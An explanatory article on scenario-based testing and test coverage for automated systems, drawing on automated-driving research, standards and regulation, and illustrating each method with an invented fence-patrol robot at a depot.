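# Scenario-based test coverage for automated systems that face intelligent adversaries

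## What is scenario-based testing, and why is it used?

Scenario-based testing checks an automated system by putting it through situations that testers have chosen and written down beforehand. The testers derive these situations from a description of where the system will work and what it must be able to do there. They play the situations out in simulation, on a test track or in the field, and report how the system behaved and how much of the description they covered. The method developed mostly in automated driving over roughly the last ten years, so most of its vocabulary and nearly all of its public evidence concern cars. Other machines that work without a human operator raise the same testing problem, and some of them must work against people who want them to fail.

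One such machine is a patrol robot that drives along the inside of a depot's fence day and night and must detect and report anyone who crosses it. The robot and all the figures about it are invented.

### The basic terms

The system under test is the automated system being tested, in a stated version and configuration. At the depot, it is the robot with a specific camera, detection software release and alarm threshold. Strictly speaking, the same robot with next month's software is a different system under test.

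The operational design domain, or ODD, states the conditions under which the makers intend the system to work, such as places, weather, light and traffic. The depot robot's domain has six factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight, dusk, darkness |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Ground | asphalt, gravel, grass |
| Clutter | empty yard, scattered pallets, dense stacks |
| Number of people | one, two, three or more |
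| Fence sector | north, east, south, west |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 combinations. Even this count relies on coarse values, since "rain" covers both a drizzle and a cloudburst.

An ODD describes the system's surroundings, and the capability description lists what the system must be able to do in them. In driving, engineers call these abilities behavioural competencies. Hawkins's guidance for car makers, *Defining operating scenarios*, gives examples from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, such as responding to stopped vehicles and yielding to pedestrians at crossings. NHTSA considers such abilities necessary for public roads but far from sufficient. The depot robot needs only three capabilities: noticing a person at the fence, telling that person from a fox, and sending the guardroom the right sector within ten seconds.

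A scenario describes how the surroundings and the task change over time. The field still uses the definitions that Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues gave in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is the development from one scene to the next, driven by actions and events. At the depot, the opening scene might have the robot at the north gate at dusk, in rain, with one person standing outside the east fence. In the scenario, the person then climbs over, drops behind some pallets and walks towards the warehouse.

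*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes three levels of detail at which testers can write the same scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for example, someone climbs the fence in bad weather while the robot is elsewhere. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as one to three people, 1 to 10 millimetres of rain an hour and a robot 20 to 150 metres away. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as one person, 4 millimetres of rain an hour and a robot 85 metres away. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and a single logical scenario contains infinitely many of them because a distance can take any value in its range.

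The test oracle is the rule or judge that then decides whether the robot did well. Hawkins describes a public set of driving scenarios from the company Voyage in which every step has a picture of the starting position, a description of what the other road users do, and an expected result for the car, which is a simple oracle. The depot's oracle could be equally simple, with the robot passing if the guardroom receives the correct sector within ten seconds of the person landing inside the fence. However, Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues point out in *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems* that a pass or fail result doesn't show the cause, and that an error in one camera frame may lead to a collision half a minute later.

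Coverage is the share of a declared set of conditions, situations or requirements that the tests have exercised. If testers have run 324 of 1,296 declared combinations, coverage is a quarter. There are other ways to count coverage, but all of them depend on what was declared.

The assurance case comes last. It is a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim about the system in use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its version a safety case. This is a formal explanation of how the developer concluded that the system is safe enough for public roads with nobody at the wheel, including the methods and results behind that conclusion. For the depot, the claim might be that the robot reports at least 99 of every 100 intrusions within its domain. The case would support that claim with test results and reasons for thinking that a staged intrusion resembles a real one.

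### Why not simply let it run?

Scenario-based testing would be unnecessary if the owner could run the system for long enough and count its failures. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how long that would take for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, almost the same.

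The calculation goes as follows. Suppose a death occurs on any given mile with probability F, the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If a car exactly as deadly as the human average would get through n miles unscathed only 5 percent of the time, then a clean record over n miles supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the car is no worse than that average. So one sets (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for n:

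n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F

The approximation holds because F is tiny. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and F is 1.09 in 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. With average human drivers, one would expect three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

That is the cheapest case, since it allows no deaths at all. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to pin down their failure rate to within 20 percent, and how far to show that they are 20 percent better than people (with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real). Their answers, all at 95 percent confidence:

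| What the driving should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the billion-mile estimates rest on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That is a fair warning, but the 275 million figure does not use this approximation, and the 8.8 billion figure assumes about 96 deaths, which is not a small number. Driverless Future counts fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people, and arrives at 291 million miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion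 among system-safety engineers, makes the more serious criticism that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles, although every developer takes precautions that give some confidence in the car before it ever drives. On this view, one should ask how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence. This seems right, and it means that the earlier confidence must come from something other than road driving.

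A decade later, Waymo's fleet has nearly reached the threshold, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than enough to measure frequent outcomes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American insurers' research institute, needed only about 50 million driverless miles to find a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. But the company still lacks the miles to isolate fatal crashes statistically, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The zero-death formula also no longer applies, because the cars have been in at least one fatal crash, whoever was at fault. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car,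 fell, and died after another car hit him.

Miles driven also provide evidence only about the conditions in which the cars drove them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list exchange about the RAND study, Thomas (2016) added that the automated fleet must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers it is compared with. Waymo acknowledges that its current cities get no appreciable snowfall, so its record supports no conclusion about driving in snow, however many miles it adds in Phoenix.

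The formula assumes that F stays the same for all n miles, but a software update may change it. In the same exchange, Chambers (2016) took the strictest position, that changing one line of code invalidates any safety claim based on use. That is about right for a new pedestrian detector but too strict for a corrected spelling mistake on a screen. Between these extremes, every major change weakens the old evidence by an amount that can't be determined from the mileage. Kalra and Paddock note that confirming an improvement statistically would take many millions more miles. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that new revisions arrive long before any fleet could finish driving the required miles, and recommends a cautious trial deployment, with the cars withdrawn if incidents are too frequent.

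Testing the depot robot on real intrusions would also take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most one intrusion in a hundred, the owner needs it to detect 299 in a row. If someone climbs the fence once a month, that takes about 25 years, which is longer than the robot will last.

### What choosing the situations buys, and what it costs

Kalra and Paddock named scenario testing among the methods that could supplement road miles. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates the field's turn towards it to 2017, the year after the RAND study. Most miles are uneventful and resemble ones the car has already driven, so testers skip the repetition and concentrate on the situations most likely to teach them something.

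Suppose the depot has fog one night in fifty, and the monthly intruder comes regardless of the weather. Fog and intruder will then coincide about once in four years. A tester who wants to know whether the robot sees people in fog can wait for a foggy night and pay someone to climb the fence, or can simulate the fog and run the climb two hundred times in a morning. When the software changes, the tester can run the same two hundred climbs again, which long operation does not allow.

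The drawback is that the results no longer have a simple statistical meaning. If the robot misses 6 of 60 staged intrusions, its miss rate in service may be much lower than 10 percent, because the testers looked for hard cases, or higher, because a hired climber in a reflective vest is easier to see than a thief. Sixty passes out of sixty would be just as ambiguous. Anyone who relies on chosen situations therefore needs a reason to think that they represent the untested ones.

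Engineers know that test scenarios may not represent the real world, and some have made checking this an explicit step. *Requirements and Scenarios Elicitation*, part of a collection of verification methods from the Austrian research institute AIT, includes a "representativeness checking" stage, where testers check whether their scenarios match the real world. Hawkins recommends comparing the scenario set with data from vehicles in operation to see whether they encountered anything the set lacks. He also concedes that open roads present too many scenarios to specify exhaustively.

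These checks help, but they are not proof. Tang and colleagues argue that the usual pass-or-fail testing gives no statistical guarantee that the testing is sufficient. They add that even testing every combination of parameters does not measure the system's underlying abilities, which is the purpose of the tests. At the depot, the system could pass all 1,296 combinations without ever being tested on a person who crawls. Zhou and colleagues found that every study in their synthesis named validating scenarios as a major challenge, because there are no standard measures of scenario quality and relevance.

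### Rain and intruders

Testing is more manageable in driving because hazards such as fog, ice and inattentive motorists do not adapt to the weaknesses of a particular car. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their calculations use a fixed failure rate per mile. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an attacker does not cause failures at a fixed rate.

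An intruder, unlike rain, can look for the robot's blind spot. Suppose the robot fails in exactly one of its 1,296 combinations: darkness, fog, gravel, dense stacks, one person, east sector. If intrusions were spread evenly across the domain, it would miss fewer than one in a thousand, which could satisfy its owner. But the monthly intruder who came regardless of the weather was a convenient assumption. A real intruder may watch the robot from across the road for a few weeks, notice that it drives past the stacked pallets on the east side without slowing, and wait for a foggy night to come there alone, when the robot will always miss him.

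## How are scenarios derived from an operating domain and a capability description?

Testers derive scenarios by combining the conditions in the operational design domain with the things the system must be able to do there. They remove combinations that cannot occur and add the ways in which the system could fail. They then turn each remaining situation into a functional scenario, then a logical one, and finally a concrete one. They give each finished test an oracle and record the condition and capability it serves. The results depend on this bookkeeping because a condition left off the list does not get tested.

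### Writing down the domain

The first list needs an agreed set of headings, or taxonomy, so that two engineers describing the same place don't leave out different things. The best-known taxonomies for driving are the British specification BSI PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503. Both divide a domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and subdivide each of these further. Scenery covers fixed surroundings such as junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, light, fog, dust and radio connectivity, and dynamic elements are the things that move.

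Of the invented depot's six factors, ground, clutter and fence sector are scenery, light and weather are environmental conditions, and the number of people is a dynamic element. A taxonomy is useful mainly for revealing missing factors. The standard's subcategories include connectivity, but none of the six factors describes the radio link that carries the robot's alarm to the guardroom.

The taxonomies rely on ordinary language, which test software can't read. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) rewrites ISO 34503 in a configuration language from Apple. Its template accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres and fills in 2.7 if the user enters nothing. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the user must choose. ASAM, an industry body that standardises formats for vehicle testing, is working on a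 common format, OpenODD, with similar aims. Once a domain is written in such a format, software can check whether a scenario lies inside it, for example by rejecting a lane 2 metres wide, though it can't detect a condition that nobody entered.

Skoglund and colleagues also distinguish restrictive definitions, in which the domain contains only the conditions it lists, from permissive ones, in which it contains everything not excluded. The depot's table lists clear weather, rain, fog and snow. Under a restrictive reading, hail is outside the domain, and the owner makes no claim about how the robot performs in it. A permissive reading includes hail, so someone has to test it. Hail may fall on the depot in either case, but the restrictive reading is better for testing because forgetting a condition then narrows the claim instead of leaving part of it untested.

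### Listing what the system must do

Even a complete operational design domain (ODD) does not specify what the system must do inside it. People who draft regulations have also had to make this distinction. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, an engineering group at the University of Warwick, proposed rewording a sentence about safety cases because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

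*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) proposes a way to fill the gap by distinguishing manoeuvres, behaviours and competencies. A manoeuvre is a physical action, such as braking. A behaviour has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency is a behaviour with specified conditions and a measure of success, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 kilometres an hour with a two-second gap. By this standard, "detect a person at the fence" is a behaviour, and it becomes a competency only once the depot specifies the conditions and what counts as detection.

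Shinde and colleagues describe each behaviour with the same five fields. For the depot robot, they might look like this:

| Field | Detecting a person at the fence |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A person crosses the fence |
| Start and end | From the moment the person lands inside until the guardroom has the alarm |
| What the robot must recognise | People walking, crouching or crawling, alone or in groups, fully or partly visible |
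| Measures | Seconds from landing to detection, distance at detection, correct sector |
| Sensitivity to the domain | Darkness and fog shorten the camera's range, and dense stacks hide people |

The domain's six factors include the number of people but not their posture, so crawling enters the tests only through the third field of the capability description.

The paper lists 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for "hubs", the yards where self-driving lorries queue and dock. All three authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops such lorries. They call the list illustrative and incomplete, and they found almost no published benchmarks for hubs. Of the sites covered in this literature, the hub is the most similar to the depot, since it is also a closed site with its own rules.

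### Crossing the two lists

Shinde and colleagues write the crossing as a formula:

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ω₆

Here b is one behaviour, ω is one complete set of conditions, and S is the family of scenarios that results from putting the behaviour in those conditions. The sets Ω₁ to Ω₆ hold the possible values for each layer of a six-layer model from PEGASUS. In this German project, 17 car makers, suppliers, test laboratories and research institutes worked on a common method for testing automated driving. The layers are road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information such as map data. They separate things that change at different speeds. At the depot, for example, the ground stays the same for years, while forklift drivers rearrange the pallets every day.

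In the paper's example, the behaviour is a lane change on a three-lane highway at night, in rain, on a slippery surface. Another vehicle moves into the target lane, 1.5 seconds from a collision at current speeds. The car passes if it keeps a minimum time gap, stays below a limit on sideways acceleration, and settles in the middle of the new lane within three seconds. The conditions also affect the oracle, because rain and darkness raise the minimum gap. The example raises it by 20 percent, but this figure is only illustrative.

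For the depot, crossing starts with the 1,296 combinations of conditions and the three capabilities. Detecting a person and reporting the right sector can both be tested in every combination. Telling a person from a fox needs different conditions, because its most important test has a fox and no person, and every combination includes at least one person. The owner can keep the 1,296 combinations for intrusions and test the fox separately under the 432 combinations of the five factors other than the number of people. That gives 1,296 + 1,296 + 432 = 3,024 pairings of a capability with a set of conditions.

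The next step is to remove combinations that cannot occur. For example, a highway closed to pedestrians needs no tests of pedestrian crossings. At the depot, no combinations can be removed, because every side of the fence has stretches of asphalt, gravel and grass, and pallets can end up anywhere. Testers can easily go too far and remove combinations that are only rare. Darkness, fog, gravel and dense stacks seldom occur together on the east side, but the robot described earlier had its one blind spot in those conditions.

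### The NHTSA framework

Eight years before the Torc paper, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) built a matrix of this kind in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for NHTSA. Their matrix has four dimensions instead of two: the manoeuvre, the elements of the ODD, the objects and events that the car must detect and respond to, and failures inside the car. They started from 24 automated driving features that companies had announced or built, grouped them into seven types, and worked out three in detail (a traffic-jam system, a highway system and a robotaxi). For each of the three, they wrote down a baseline domain and went through ordinary driving in it to find what the car might meet.

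They then matched each event with acceptable responses. If a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk, the car may yield, slow down or stop. If debris lies in the lane, it may also change lanes or steer around it. These tables are a partial oracle, since they rule out speeding up towards the pedestrian but do not specify how early or how hard the car must brake. The researchers deliberately left this open because they wanted metrics without built-in thresholds.

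A tester first fills in the four dimensions. In the report's sample scenario, the manoeuvre is a low-speed merge, and the domain elements are a straight, flat main road with a 45 mph limit, clear lane markings, normal traffic, dry weather and daylight. The car must respond to the vehicles beside it, and none of its systems fail. The tester then makes each entry precise, including the position of the sun. In the report's suggested version with a failure, the tester unplugs the cable between the GPS antenna and the receiver after the car starts moving but before it changes lanes. Testers can also raise the difficulty in steps, from an empty neighbouring lane to one where the gaps are too small to merge.

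The same scenario can be used for a black-box or a white-box test. A black-box test checks only the outcome, such as whether the car avoided an obstacle safely. A white-box test also measures what happened inside the system, including the range at which it detected the obstacle, whether it classified the obstacle correctly, and how quickly it reacted. White-box testing requires access that an outside assessor may not have, but it can show that a car avoided the obstacle only by luck.

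Thorn and colleagues ran no tests for the report, so it shows how to write scenarios but not whether they find faults. They also warned that tests of single behaviours may have limited value for judging a whole system, and recommended chaining them into longer operations. According to later slides on the website of NIST, the American standards institute, the framework provides a way to describe scenarios, but more research is needed to identify the cases worth testing. The depot example has the same gap, with 3,024 pairings and no ranking among them.

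### Adding what can go wrong

Crossing the lists produces every combination of their items and nothing else. Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to its causes, so it can reveal conditions that nobody listed.

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, at MIT. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, and then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, they consider four ways it could cause harm: it may be missing, come when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time, or stop too soon or last too long. Finally they look for causes, which need not involve a broken part. At the depot, the loss is an intruder who reaches the warehouse unreported, and the main control action is the alarm.

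| How the alarm goes wrong | At the depot | A cause that testers can stage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Someone crosses and the guardroom hears nothing | The intruder crawls |
| Unneeded | The robot reports a fox, and after ten foxes the guard ignores it | A fox runs along the fence |
| Wrong time | The alarm arrives after thirty seconds | The radio link is weak behind the stacks |
| Stops too soon | The alarm ends and the guard assumes it was false | The person drops behind pallets |

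The second row leads to a failure that involves both the robot and the guard. A tester would be unlikely to think of it from a table of weather and ground surfaces.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. The standard directs engineers to look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a known limitation into dangerous behaviour. If a camera's limitation is that it performs poorly in glare, a low sun directly behind the fence is a triggering condition. The depot's domain includes dusk but not the direction of the sun, so the owner must either add sun direction to the domain or specify it in individual scenarios. Shinde and colleagues intend their fifth field, on sensitivity to the domain, to help find triggering conditions by recording which conditions make a behaviour harder.

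ISO 34502, the international standard for evaluating the safety of automated driving with scenarios, sorts disturbances by the part of the driving task they affect. Perception disturbances, such as fog or a hidden pedestrian, prevent the car from sensing its surroundings correctly. Traffic disturbances, such as another vehicle cutting in, require a decision. Vehicle control disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a slippery road, affect how the car moves. The depot robot faces all three kinds: glare, a forklift in its path, and loose gravel under its wheels.

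The standard also requires a developer to handle only reasonably foreseeable scenarios in which a competent and careful human driver could prevent the crash. If a lorry sheds its load a few metres ahead of the car, even a good driver may hit it, and the car does not have to do better. Without such a limit, the list of scenarios would be endless. However, the depot has no obvious benchmark equivalent to the human driver. One candidate is an attentive guard in the robot's position, although a guard would also hear the fence rattle. According to *Road vehicles*, an entry in the catalogue of the Senegalese standards body ASN, the framework applies to limited-access highways and does not address misuse or cybersecurity.

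### From words to three tests

In one possible functional scenario for detecting a person at the fence, someone climbs over in daylight in plain view of the robot. In a second, someone climbs over at dusk in the rain and hides behind pallets. In a third, two people climb over on a foggy night after the robot's lamp has failed.

Each of them then gets ranges. The dusk scenario can keep the earlier ranges for rain and distance, and needs one more, the 1 to 6 seconds that the climber takes to reach cover after landing. A tester or an algorithm then picks the values for the concrete tests:

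| Test | Fixed conditions | Events | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-01 | Daylight, clear, asphalt, empty yard, one person, north sector, robot 40 m away | An adult climbs over and walks towards the warehouse | The guardroom receives "north" within 10 seconds of the landing |
| D-02 | Dusk, rain at 4 mm an hour, gravel, scattered pallets, one person, east sector, robot 85 m away | The climber drops behind pallets 3 seconds after landing and stays there | The guardroom receives "east" within 10 seconds, and the alarm stays on while the climber hides |
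| D-03 | Darkness, fog with 60 m visibility, grass, dense stacks, two people, west sector, robot 50 m away | Testers disconnect the lamp, and two people climb over five minutes later | The guardroom receives a fault message within one minute of the disconnection, whether or not the robot later reports the climbers |

D-03 needs a different oracle because the robot can't be expected to see in the dark without its lamp. The owner can still expect a warning that the robot can't see, so that a guard can walk the west side instead.

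All three oracles are black-box rules, so to learn why a test failed, testers should also record when the detection software first labelled something as a person. If this happened after two seconds and the alarm arrived after fourteen, the camera worked and the fault lies somewhere between the detector and the guardroom.

The last step is to record where each test came from. The entry for D-02 would name the software version, the six domain values, the capability, and the row of the hazard table in which the alarm stops too soon. Skoglund and colleagues, drawing on ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, say each requirement must have a unique identifier, a status, an owner, and links to its source and to everything engineers derive from it. They also want a record of every change to the domain, including the reason for it and who approved it.

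Such a trace is useful in both directions. If the depot paves the gravel on the east side, a search for "gravel, east" will find D-02, which describes a place that no longer exists. A search in the other direction finds capabilities without tests, and in this example it would show that nobody has written a test for the fox.

A trace records only what the testers meant to exercise, so someone also has to check what happened in the run. If the robot in D-02 spots the climber while he is still on top of the fence, the alarm reaches the guardroom before the pallets can hide him. The test then meets its ten-second limit without showing whether the robot can find someone who is already hidden.

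### Experts or recordings

The lists so far have come from people who know the subject. Engineers can also put such knowledge into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations allowed between them, and have software generate every scene it permits. This is thorough and repeatable, and it can produce situations that have never occurred. But an ontology contains only what its creators thought of, including their mistakes. Thorn and colleagues warn that even a harmless-looking assumption, such as other drivers obeying the rules of the road, can make scenarios unrealistic. Simple errors also occur. Shinde and colleagues write that their hub group has the largest share of behaviours that combine steering with speed control, but in their own table it has the smallest, one in five.

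The alternative is to start from recordings. Developers search driving logs for events such as cut-ins, measure speeds and distances, and use these measurements to set the ranges of logical scenarios. Such ranges are realistic and preserve connections that experts find hard to write down, such as the one between visibility and driving speed.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and infer the domain itself from recordings. Their method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ on every recorded condition xᵢ. The function equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines all N functions into a single score for any new condition x:

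α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded conditions lie near x and each contributes 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition x counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using held-out recordings, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of conditions like the recorded ones. In their aviation example, that share is 10 percent.

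That example used data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true domains were known, so the results could be checked. More than 99 percent of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, at the chosen threshold it identified only 59 percent of the points in the vertical domain and 46 percent of those in the horizontal one, despite using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded conditions, respectively. The researchers explain that the recordings included no conditions from large parts of the known domain.

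The method does much better than drawing one outer boundary around all the data. In a further experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical domain and checked how often each approach wrongly included points from it. The outer boundary did so 55 percent of the time and the new method 4 percent. The new method's rate fell to about half a percent when the researchers supplied examples of excluded conditions.

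Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred domain reflects where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. It therefore includes any unsafe conditions in the data and omits valid conditions that were never recorded. They present the method as support for expert work, not a replacement for it.

Recordings alone would not be enough for the depot. A year of patrol logs contains thousands of hours of weather, light and moving pallets, which is plenty for setting realistic ranges. But with one intruder a month, it contains only about twelve intrusions, and only those that somebody noticed. If the robot always misses people who crawl, no alarm in its log will lead a tester to one. The experts' list is the better source for such cases. A sensible approach is to take capabilities and hazards from experts, take ranges from recordings, and then search the recordings for anything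 the experts' list doesn't cover. Shinde and colleagues suggest labelling fleet logs with their 21 behaviours in a similar way, but leave it as future work.

### The UN regulation

Regulators now want to see this derivation. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, and in a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft, with the provisional number 185. It will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. The EU already has its own rules, published on EUR-Lex, which require manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant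 scenarios".

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* goes through the scenario requirements paragraph by paragraph. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and benefits if the rules sound demanding, but it quotes the text at length. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. The scenarios must include nominal situations, critical ones that need prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and failures of the system itself. D-01, D-02 and D-03 would fit these three categories fairly well, although the regulation covers road vehicles, not patrol robots.

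The manufacturer must also explain how it selected the scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which metrics and targets it used. Assessors then judge the results from simulation, test track and road together. A mileage total by itself will not be enough, but Foretellix goes too far in concluding that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence", since road testing is one of the three sources.

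In the passages that Foretellix quotes, the regulation does not define "reasonable". The manufacturer proposes the metric and the target, and the authority decides whether they are good enough. According to the session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This seems sensible for systems as varied as a robotaxi and a highway lorry, but it leaves a lot to individual assessors, who may accept quite different sets of scenarios.

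Assessors also run their own confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the relevant paragraph, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let them choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, based on the system description and the claims in the safety case. The guidance meant to make such judgements more uniform was still a draft, which the responsible working party was due to discuss in mid-September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

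## How are concrete test cases generated and chosen?

A logical scenario gives ranges of values, but a test needs fixed ones. Software can pick them in several ways, and the method determines how the owner can use the results. Random tests can show how often the system will fail in service, provided the test values follow real conditions or someone corrects for the difference. The other methods look for failures, or for the conditions under which failures begin.

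| Method | How it picks tests | Main use of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array | A small set that contains every pair (or triple) of values | Finding faults that a few conditions cause together |
| Random sampling | Conditions appear as often as in service | Estimating the failure rate |
| Importance sampling | Hard conditions appear more often, and a formula corrects for it | Estimating the failure rate with fewer tests |
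| Search-based testing | Varies the tests that came closest to failure | Finding failures |
| Adaptive stress testing | Chooses events step by step and favours probable ones | Finding the likeliest failures |
| Boundary search | Tests where the results change sharply | Locating the limits of performance |
| Generative models | Imitate recordings or follow a written request | Supplying new scenarios |

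### Covering the combinations

Testers can cover the whole range of every parameter when there are only a few. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of a car avoiding an obstacle at a T-junction, varying its speed, the road friction and the time left before a collision. Steering around the obstacle avoided 81 percent of the collisions and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 kilometres an hour compared with braking alone. They report full coverage of the parameter space, but it has only three dimensions. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 tests with three parameters and a million with six.

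A covering array is a much smaller set of tests that still contains every combination of values for any two factors (or any three, for a larger array). The invented depot's six factors have 166 such pairs of values, for example "fog and gravel". Each test contains 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. Weather and fence sector have four values each, so any array needs at least 4 × 4 = 16 tests.

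To build the array, one starts with all 16 combinations of weather and sector. One then adds the light, choosing for each test the value that supplies the most missing pairs, and continues in the same way with ground, clutter and number of people. If a pair fits into none of the existing tests, one adds another test. Free software such as NIST's ACTS tool automates this procedure. With some care, the depot needs no extra tests:

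| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | daylight, asphalt, empty, 1 person | dusk, gravel, pallets, 2 | darkness, grass, stacks, 3+ | dusk, gravel, stacks, 1 |
| Rain | dusk, grass, stacks, 2 | daylight, gravel, stacks, 3+ | darkness, asphalt, pallets, 1 | darkness, gravel, empty, 2 |
| Fog | darkness, asphalt, pallets, 3+ | darkness, grass, empty, 1 | daylight, gravel, pallets, 2 | dusk, asphalt, stacks, 3+ |
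| Snow | daylight, gravel, stacks, 1 | darkness, asphalt, empty, 2 | dusk, grass, empty, 3+ | daylight, grass, pallets, 1 |

These 16 tests contain all 166 pairs but are just over one percent of the 1,296 combinations. If the robot always fails on gravel in fog, the test that combines them, in the south sector, will reveal it. But the array misses the single blind spot described earlier, because its only foggy test in the east is on grass in an empty yard, not on gravel among dense stacks. An array for triples would need at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests and could still miss a fault that depends on six values at once.

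### Sampling at random, and correcting for it

A covering array treats fog and clear weather as equally important. To estimate a failure rate, testers also need the operational profile, which is the probability distribution p of conditions in actual use. In Monte Carlo sampling, they draw n tests from p and divide the number of failures by n. Failures are as rare in these tests as on the road, but a simulator can run day and night on many computers.

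Importance sampling is faster because it draws tests from another distribution, q, in which difficult conditions are more common. Each failure then receives a weight that corrects for the change:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th test, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed in it and 0 otherwise. If a condition appears in the tests 25 times as often as in service, each failure under that condition counts as 1/25 of a failure.

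Suppose that the depot has fog one night in fifty, and that the robot misses 30 percent of intruders in fog and one in a thousand otherwise. Its owner doesn't know these miss rates and simulates 2,000 intrusions, half of them in fog. With average luck, the results are:

| | Fog | No fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nights, p | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Share of tests, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, p/q | 0.04 | 1.96 |
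| Missed intruders | 300 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Weighted misses | 12 | 1.96 |

The raw miss rate is 301 in 2,000, or 15 percent. The weighted rate is 13.96 in 2,000, or about 0.7 percent, which is the robot's true miss rate in service. Ordinary random sampling would need more than three times as many tests for the same precision.

The estimate in the example depends heavily on the single miss without fog, which has as much weight as 49 misses in fog. One more miss without fog would raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.80 percent. The estimate would also be wrong if the owner tested only in fog, because misses on other nights would never appear and no weighting could account for them. The formula therefore works only if q gives some probability to every situation in which the system could fail.

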